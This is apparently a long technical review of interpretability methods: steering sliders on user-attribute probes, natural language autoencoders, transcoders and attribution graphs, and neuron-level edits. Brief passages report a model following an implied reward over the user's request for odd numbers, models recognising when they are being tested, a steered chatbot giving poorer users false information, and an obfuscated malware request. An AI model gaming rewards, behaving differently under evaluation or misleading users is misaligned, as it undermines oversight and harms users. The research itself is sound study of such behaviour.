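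The vector comes from a second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues call control probes. They trained these on the same labels, but with activations from the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. To compare the two sets, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards contrasting users, and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the users, which guessing would get right half the time.

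| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: accuracy when reading | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes: accuracy when reading | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes: success when steering | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: success when steering | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

On all four attributes, the control probes were slightly worse at reading the model's internal state but better at steering it. Their steering advantage, out of 30 questions per attribute, ranged from one question for socioeconomic status to four for gender and education. Chen and colleagues suggest that they steer better because they were trained on activations from moments when the model was about to carry out many different requests, not just name an attribute.

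The added sentence prompts the model to infer the user's gender, and the model might do so only then. So a display of "female" doesn't show that the model had already inferred this when it began a reply about clothes. The control probes' accuracy is better evidence that it had, because they use activations from just before the reply.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

Suppose one number in an activation rises with both the user's age and the length of their message, while a second number rises by the same amount with length alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels out length and leaves age. But steering along the probe's direction raises the first number and lowers the second, so later layers receive signs of a shorter message as well as an older user. If older and younger users write messages of similar length, their average activations differ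 only in the first number, and raising that number alone would change the represented age without changing the represented length.

This cleaner change is the mean difference, the average activation for one group minus the average for the other. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared it with probes using a range of directions:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

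Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for variation within groups, as the probe in the example corrects for message length. When λ is very large, w points along the mean difference.

They tested three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and set the strength of each direction so that all directions equally disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences. The best probes scored a random example with the concept higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the mean difference. But directions closer to the mean difference steered the models better in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

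For truthfulness, steering with the best probe shifted the models towards true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the mean difference did. For positive or negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either. The advantage of these in-between directions shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

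Both sets of TalkTuner probes are trained classifiers, so the mean difference might steer better than either. But Sadeghi and Becker's results concern directions computed from a formula, and only a test on TalkTuner would show whether it does.

Some attributes barely respond to steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that success depends on whether the model's output layer can read the concept directly from the activation. In its tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering raised the target answer's probability by 77 percentage points for continents, but typically by less than one point for concepts related to odd and even numbers. An activation can also contain a concept in a form that adding a vector doesn't change. A slider with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the attribute.

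### What users found with the controls

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people, mostly students and researchers, to use TalkTuner for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check the dashboard's reading of it.

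Nearly half of the participants identified biased answers. One had asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to 8 days when he set his socioeconomic status to low. A woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male. Participants rated their wish to use the controls 6 out of 7 on average.

The study also supports a link between the dashboard's readings and the chatbot's ordinary behaviour. One man's dashboard showed him as female, and the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, where the reading was wrong about the user but matched the replies. However, the same words in a conversation could have led to both the reading and the suggestions, without either causing the other.

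Weaver describes a 2025 workshop where participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. A probe trained on invented conversations can learn how a language model portrays poor people and then apply that stereotype to users. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they should compare their invented conversations with human data.

### Whether the original answer used the attribute

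In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After they added a vector to shift its internal state towards representing a user of low socioeconomic status, it wrote that there were no direct flights. This shows that the added vector can affect the answer, and that the chatbot can give poorer users false information. But it doesn't show that the first answer depended on an estimate of the user's wealth.

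The vector may introduce information that played no part in the original answer, just as a travel agent who hears that a customer is poor might change their advice even if they had never thought about the customer's money before. This is the reverse of the earlier risk grade example, where editing the displayed variable did nothing. TalkTuner's control does change the answers, but a user may still be wrong to conclude "it suggested dresses because it took me for a woman".

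This hardly matters to someone who only wants a different reply, because the real model produces the reply on the screen. Two further tests are useful for someone who wants to know why they got the first reply. The causal experiment in the TalkTuner paper compares steered answers with each other and includes neither test.

The first test is to remove the attribute from the original run. If v has length 1, the experimenter can replace x with x − (x·v)v, which removes the component along v. If the flight advice stays the same, it probably didn't depend on v. The model could still have used the attribute, because other directions may carry the same information. Sadeghi and Becker mention erasure methods that address this by removing several directions, or everything that a linear probe could use. If the advice changes, it depended on v, but v may also carry information other than wealth.

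The second test swaps in the attribute's natural value from another input. The experimenter asks the same question in a conversation with a wealthier user, saves the activation x′, and replaces x with x + ((x′ − x)·v)v. This is an interchange intervention on a single direction. The model's own activations determine the size of the change, whereas Chen and colleagues chose their strength of 8 by trying it on a few other questions. If the model then gives the same answer it gives the wealthier user, that is much better evidence that it uses this direction.

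*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) treats a related experiment as the best available standard. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They had found the model's internal feature for Texas with a transcoder, an interpretable stand-in for part of the network. When they suppressed that feature and put in the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", as expected if it uses the state to find the capital.

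Swaps can also exaggerate an effect if researchers choose the direction for its effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) study a small Qwen model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. Copying the whole final activation from one review into another moved the answer exactly as far as changing the review itself. Copying only one direction, which they had trained to change the answer, moved it three times as far.

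To a first approximation, the effects of the separate parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction moves the answer three times as far as the whole activation does, the other parts must move it back by twice the whole effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess effect by training the direction to match the natural effect instead of rewarding a larger one. At some places inside the network, trained directions had an effect although copying the whole activation had no significant effect. A slider could therefore work at a place that the model doesn't ordinarily use for that attribute. Comparing the slider's effect with the effect of copying the whole activation would reveal this.

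### Activations the model never produces on its own

Any edit to an activation may produce an activation that no ordinary input would produce. When later layers process it, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the model's usual computation.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" of this kind in a network with three hidden units. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is the third unit plus twice the second, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. The first unit is not connected to the output.

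Suppose the experimenter now swaps in the value from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs and the second doesn't differ, so the swap adds 2 to each. The output becomes 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, as it would if the experimenter had found where the network stores its input. But the swap changed the output through the second unit, which is zero on every real input.

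The paper suggests removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeating the swap. In this example, only the second unit remains, and it is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether such a dormant pathway explains one of the published cases.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that steering with a mean difference can cause the same problem. In its example, a network puts a case in class A if any of three hidden units is active. Real class A cases activate the first or second unit, and real class B cases activate none. Adding the mean difference moves two class B cases into class A, but it moves one of them by activating the third unit, which no real case activates. Someone who looked only at the output would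 count both as successes.

They also found that three common intervention methods took language models' activations outside their natural distribution. This is harmless for many purposes if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But an edit that looks harmless in one context can change the output in another, so testing a slider on a few conversations doesn't rule out unexpected effects in others.

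Combining values from natural activations doesn't guarantee a natural activation either. Suppose a model's activations all lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem for learned swaps by adding a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones with the same variable values. They caution that the penalty isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

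Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under practical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. But prompts produce only a countable set of points in a continuous space, so even a tiny, harmless change would almost surely miss all of them. The theorem doesn't cover two things that matter more: how far the steered activation is from those points, and whether the later layers respond to the difference.

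*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tests steering on questions such as "What day comes four days after Monday?" Steering in a straight line from one concept to another moved activations outside the region they naturally occupy. Steering along a curved surface fitted to that region gave outputs much closer to those the model produces without steering.

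The later layers may also correct some of the error. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesizes that successive layers pull a disturbed activation back towards natural ones, and that steering works when it pushes the activation far enough to settle in a different region of natural activations. If so, a steered reply may often come from fairly ordinary computation. This correction would also explain why weak steering sometimes does nothing.

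With the software library *reward-lens* (2026), developers can at least record the normal spread of activations and flag an edited activation that lies too far outside it. The library treats a flagged edit as probably harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in output. TalkTuner steers ten layers at once, so a similar warning would help on its dashboard. But a useful slider will usually have a large effect, and users couldn't tell from the warning whether that effect was genuine.

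### Turning activations into English and back

TalkTuner's developers had to choose the four attributes in advance. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by describing an activation in free text, which a researcher can then edit. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two activations:

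loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To report how well this works, the researchers divide the loss by the loss from always guessing the average activation h̄:

variance recovered = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the description is no better than guessing the average. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then used a penalty to keep the verbaliser close to that style.

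They tested the descriptions on a rhyme. The prompt gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The edit had four steps:

1. The verbaliser described the activation at the line break, and its description mentioned a rabbit.
2. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
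3. The reconstructor turned both descriptions into activations, and the researchers subtracted the original from the edited one.
4. They added the difference to the model's activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen strength.

The steering succeeded about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At high enough strengths, "rabbit" disappeared, but some of the new lines were odd. One ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

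This is steering, so it has the same weakness as TalkTuner's slider: a vector built from the word "mouse" might push the model toward "mouse" whether or not it had planned "rabbit". Replacing the activation with the reconstructed "mouse" version is closer to the swap test. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku write "mouse" when applied at a layer where earlier work had located the plan. The evidence for a planned rhyme at that point is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Opus.

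A second edit doesn't name the new answer. The system prompt implied a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. They took this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. On that reading, the activation affects the choice, but it might represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief.

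### A description can identify an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that the training score rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not it is right about what the activation does. They imagine an activation that appears with apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description mentions these words and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, removing the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would not lower the score.

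Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results fit this objection. They deleted single claims about the input text from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but false claims related to the topic helped reconstruction more than unrelated false ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. These tests cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check, and claims about the model's reasoning might be less reliable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* similarly calls some descriptions "plausible" instead of "true" because there is no ground truth for the underlying computation.

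The developers don't treat the score as proof. They advise reading descriptions for themes instead of specific claims, giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring words, and confirming conclusions with other methods. This approach helped explain why an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that, well before it replied, the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes activations less carefully, as encoding "Claude's thoughts".

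Šekrst and Geld reply that confirmation is hardest in the cases that matter most, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that descriptions mentioned testing more often on real tests than in ordinary use, and usually less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. But the same pattern would appear if the activations represented only that a prompt looked artificial.

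Šekrst and Geld want tools to show the identifying and explanatory parts of a description in separate fields, and to mark untested explanations as hypotheses. They also propose editing an explanatory clause to see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. This test would catch many false explanations, but a clause could still pass because the added vector is powerful. Researchers would therefore also need to remove the original content or replace it with a natural value.

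## Interventions on an interpretable replacement network

TalkTuner's sliders and natural language autoencoders give access to an activation, but they don't show how one internal step leads to the next. Some researchers therefore trace those steps in a replacement model, like the partly interpretable copy of Claude described earlier. They can intervene on any interpretable part of such a copy and use a diagram of the copy to predict how the intervention should affect the rest. Those predictions are about the copy, so researchers have to test separately whether the original network responds in the same way.

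### What a transcoder reads and writes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between token positions. Its other main components, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process each position separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. Each component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input.

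Many neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. A transcoder avoids this problem. It is a separate small network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output through a much larger set of units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and people can often tell what each one responds to.

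The sparse autoencoder, an older tool, also has features, but it rebuilds an activation from that same activation, so it describes what the network represents. A transcoder imitates a computation, and it can produce the right output by the wrong method. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underestimated how radical the change from sparse autoencoders to transcoders was.

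At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a cross-layer version. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, and a_ℓ lists the activations of the features that read it. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. The matrices D hold the vectors that features write, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction of the real MLP output y_ℓ. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

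reconstruction loss = the sum over layers of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ · the sum over features of tanh(c · ‖w_i‖ · a_i)

The vector w_i concatenates what feature i writes at all layers, and λ and c are constants. Since tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature is penalized little more than a moderately active one, so the penalty roughly counts active features.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features.

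### Exact agreement on one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs and leaving attention unchanged. An error in one layer alters the input to the next, so errors build up. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, and before any edits, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. It would presumably do better on ordinary text, because the test prompts included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which made them harder than average.

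Researchers can remove the disagreement between the replacement network and the original on a particular prompt. They record the transcoder's error at each layer and position and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the scaling factors that the network uses to normalise its activations. The resulting "local replacement model" matches every activation and output of the original on that prompt.

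The error term guarantees this match, however bad the transcoder is. Suppose one part of a network squares its input, and the transcoder has learned 2x + 1 instead. For an input of 3, the original gives 9 and the transcoder gives 7, so the error term is 2 and the corrected total is 9. If an edit changes the input to 4, the original gives 16, while the transcoder gives 9, and adding the same error term brings the total to 11. A transcoder that always output zero would also match for an input of 3, with an error term of 9. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere.

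The frozen parts also limit what the copy can explain. In one example, Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The copy shows that Haiku outputs "B" because that is the correct option's letter. It doesn't show how Haiku identified the correct option, which depends on the frozen attention patterns. Error terms can hide the computation as well. When a user disguised a request for malware with jumbled spelling and capitals, nearly everything in the copy at those tokens was error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why Haiku refused.

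### Changing "Texas" to "California"

The researchers draw the local model as an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight, and the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. The researchers usually keep about a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

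For the earlier question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph that Lindsey and colleagues drew has a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas. These combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. If the path through Texas is real, changing the state halfway along it should change the capital. The test goes as follows:

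1. Run Haiku on a similar prompt about a city in California and find the features that represent California.
2. Run Haiku on the Dallas prompt and suppress what the Texas features write.
3. Add what the California features would write.
4. Let the rest of Haiku process the result and read the answer.

The answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the specific answer the graph predicts. The original network produced this answer, and the copy was used only to choose which features to change.

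Some agreement in such tests is almost automatic. If the graph has an arrow from feature A to feature B, suppressing A in the original model will almost always suppress B, because the experiment applies the same fixed weights that define the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the later effects as the real test. In the Dallas example, the informative result is that the later layers produced the capital of the inserted state.

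The results also call for caution because the edits were often strong. To change an output, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation, or insert new ones at well above their usual strength. They suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect, so a user can't infer from a successful swap what a moderate change at an arbitrary layer would do. Even edits that have broadly the expected effect can produce the wrong exact result. When Haiku added 36 and 59, suppressing the 6 gave 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9, but suppressing the 9 gave 91 instead of 92.

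### How well the graphs predict edits

Ameisen and colleagues also measured agreement more systematically on 20 prompts. They removed each feature in the graph in turn, recorded how the later features changed in the original network, and compared these changes with the influence that the graph assigns to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranks all the effects in the right order. This makes the graph useful for choosing which edits to try. But they compared only the sizes of the effects, so the correlation doesn't measure how often the graph correctly predicted whether a feature would go up or down.

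A second measurement tested the whole local model by making the same change in the copy and the original and comparing the effects in later layers. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two responses of equal size with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would have exactly that error, so the error at this stage could be mostly in direction. The errors compounded over later layers. The responses gradually diverged in direction, and their sizes could end up very different, perhaps because the copy's scaling factors are frozen.

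Larger transcoders matched the original model's next token more often, but their responses to edits matched the original's slightly less well in direction and much less well in size. A developer who chose a transcoder by its next-token score could therefore end up with less reliable "what if" controls.

The comparisons also favor the replacement network in one respect, because the researchers froze attention in the original network too. Editing a feature might ordinarily change where the model attends, and the tests exclude that effect. A "what if" control would do better to use the graph to suggest an edit, then run the original network with nothing frozen and show the user that result.

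### A memorised example

Olah built a toy case in which a transcoder learns something its target never learned. The target takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two ReLU neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Most of the training inputs are random. Trained on these alone, the transcoder finds almost exactly the right features. Olah then made 5% of the inputs the same point p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The target treats p like any other input. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p and writes out p:

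p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

Its ordinary features for those three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p. This lowers the sparsity loss, because one active feature adds less to it than three. Olah found that such features appear when the data contain enough repetition and the sparsity penalty is strong enough.

The transcoder's output is correct at p but can be wrong when p is edited. Suppose λ = 1, b = 2, and only the memorised feature responds near p. At p, the sum p·x is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it correctly writes 1 in each of the first three places. If the first number is lowered to 0.5, the target returns 0.5, 1, 1, but the feature's activation in the transcoder falls to 0.5, so all three outputs fall to 0.5. Someone using the transcoder to answer "what if" questions would wrongly conclude that the target's second and third outputs depend on the first input.

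Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes as each input changes. At p, the target's table has 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the simplified example, the memorised feature gives a block of nine 1s. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the training loss:

‖J_target − J_transcoder‖²

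Computing the full tables for a real network would take a lot of computation. Olah instead compares J·v for the two networks, where v is a random direction. This amounts to making the same tiny random edit to both inputs and penalising the transcoder if its output changes differently from the other network's.

In the toy case, this removed the memorised feature, though the ordinary features stayed slightly shifted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and lists some problems. A transcoder can produce the right slopes using barely active features with large weights, which the sparsity loss hardly penalises. If real networks use superposition, their Jacobians also contain side effects that a good explanation should leave out, so a perfect match isn't desirable. The penalty also covers only very small edits around the training inputs, which excludes larger ones such as replacing Texas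 with California.

### A skipped step

A cross-layer transcoder can also get every output right and leave out a step. Consider a small network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If it's the other way round, f is 1, and if a and b are equal, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

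i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

Researchers set these weights by hand, so they knew the right explanation. They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table, detecting combinations of a, b, c and d and writing the final answer i directly. In this transcoder, e, f, g and h therefore have no effect on i.

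The mistake shows up only when someone edits the middle step. Start with a and c true, and b and d false:

| Edit | e | g | i in the network | i in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Make b true | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set e to 0 by hand | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The lookup table gives the right answer after any input flip, so it is behaviourally faithful on these 16 cases. It isn't mechanistically faithful, because it leaves out a step that the network uses. In the earlier loan example, by contrast, the screen showed a risk grade that the decision code never read.

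The sparsity loss encourages this shortcut because it penalizes the length of all the vectors a feature writes, joined end to end. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 at each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2, while four separate features writing one vector each would have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, letting it write the results of later steps therefore adds less to the loss than using separate features. One suggested fix is to penalize each layer's vector separately, but in an informal trial on a Qwen 3 model, this made little difference to how many features were active at each layer.

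There is some evidence of the same bias in real language models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders that write only to their own layer had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the attributed influence on the top output came from the first two layers in cross-layer graphs, but in single-layer graphs the influence built up steadily with depth.

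The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same answer. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and correctly continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The single-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed the answer to "selling", and a similar edit worked on a made-up licence that the model can't have memorised. The cross-layer graph has no equivalent features and suggests pure memorisation.

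Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer graph could be partly right. But the edits worked in the original network, and a user with only the cross-layer graph would not have known to try them. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the same risk. In a prompt about the country whose capital is Copenhagen, their cross-layer version replaced a chain of seven steps with features in the first layer. This made the graph much easier to read, but if the 18-layer model does go through such a chain, the graph misrepresents its mechanism.

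Some researchers reply that a missing step matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. They want to see the XOR transcoder fail on inputs other than 1 and −1. A counterargument is that two methods can agree on every input and still be different, as repeated addition and the multiplication taught in school do. The dispute is easier to settle for "what if" controls than for explanations in general. If users can edit only the inputs, these researchers are right that only predictions on new inputs matter. If users can also edit an intermediate step, then "setting e to 0 changes nothing" is a false prediction.

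### Good copies with poor levers

In 2026, several groups tested replacement models in ways that distinguish how well they copy the original model from how well they can be used to control it. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that keep notes between conversations. These models extract facts to store, decide whether to add, change or delete a note, and later answer questions from their notes. For each operation, the researchers traced a graph with single-layer transcoders, removed the ten features that recurred most, and compared the effect with that of removing random active features from the same layers.

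For the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, the replacement model's top token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. Removing the traced features for deciding what to do with a note changed the probability of the model's chosen token by 26 percentage points more than removing random features did. Removing the traced features for extracting facts or answering questions had no detectable effect beyond that of removing random ones. The match rate therefore didn't show which graphs contained features whose removal would affect the output. The smallest model may spread fact extraction and question answering over more than ten features, so the result doesn't prove that those two graphs were wrong. In the 4-billion-parameter model, all three operations showed clear effects, including 70 points for extracting facts.

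Reconstruction error can also mislead because a substitute that reproduces an MLP's output less closely may still better preserve the whole model's predictions when it replaces the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders for Gemma 3 4B with a much simpler substitute, the MLP itself with only its most active neurons left on. At first, the neurons did worse on every measure, as Ameisen and colleagues had also found. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear correction for the neurons' combined output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, even though the reconstruction was still much worse. Apparently, some of what transcoders are trained to reproduce makes no difference to the model's behaviour.

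The researchers also compared Jacobians, which measure the response to tiny edits. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Almost all of that came from features that closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were also copies of neurons. Even in a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately.

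One of the other features may therefore disappear when someone retrains the transcoder, and a slider attached to it would disappear too. LIME has a similar instability. The other features may still be useful, since they picked out specific two-word phrases that neurons almost never isolated. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured only responses to tiny changes, not to the large edits that researchers usually make. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most heavily to later layers resembled neurons least. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, which is consistent with the skipped step in the XOR network.

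### Edits to an image generator

The most varied tests of the graphs' predictions come from image generation. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1 schnell, which turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The generator processes text and image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. They edited a feature by multiplying its activation by a chosen number, then let the rest of the generator run. People then labelled the pictures without knowing which edit had produced them.

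In the graphs, about 90% of the influence at the first step came from the text stream, but only 5% at the last. If that is right, edits to text features should work only in the early steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of pictures, but suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none of 36.

Another graph contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses the features for cats. Mazur and colleagues predicted that reversing this feature alone would not turn a dog into a cat, because other features would still push the picture toward a dog. Reversing it produced no cats in 36 attempts. Suppressing the dog features alone usually removed the dog but produced a cat only once. Doing both produced a cat in 36% of pictures, but they also changed the strength of the edits, so the combination may not account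 for the whole increase.

The edits that changed nothing are especially informative. The researchers multiplied activations by numbers as extreme as −60, far outside anything the generator produces by itself, and an edit that strong might change a picture for many reasons. A correct prediction that it will do nothing is therefore stronger evidence than a correct prediction of a change. Suppressing two features whose influence in a graph was about 1% of the main source's left all 85 pictures unchanged.

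The graphs looked less useful when compared with a simple baseline. FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Across eight such prompts, suppressing the red feature and three others chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 82% of pictures. Choosing the three features that were most often active alongside the red one gave 77%, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Suppressing the graph's choices destroyed the object less often, in 14% of pictures compared with 22%.

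Error terms are also a problem in image generators. In graphs for image features, they carried 30% of the total influence, compared with 46% for interpretable features. A prediction from the graph holds these errors constant, but the edit may change them in the generator. Each graph also explains only one feature at one step, so finding out how an edit changes the picture requires running the full generator.

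### Using the network's own neurons

If the most reliable transcoder features are copies of neurons, the copies may be unnecessary. Editing a neuron changes the real system directly, so there is no reconstruction error to correct. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly on those neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study networks without untangling them first.

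In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, November 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the topic is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John. A slider labeled with that description would change the model's computation, but the user would have the wrong idea of what it does.

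They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A user who switches off one relevant neuron may therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the neuron played no part. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

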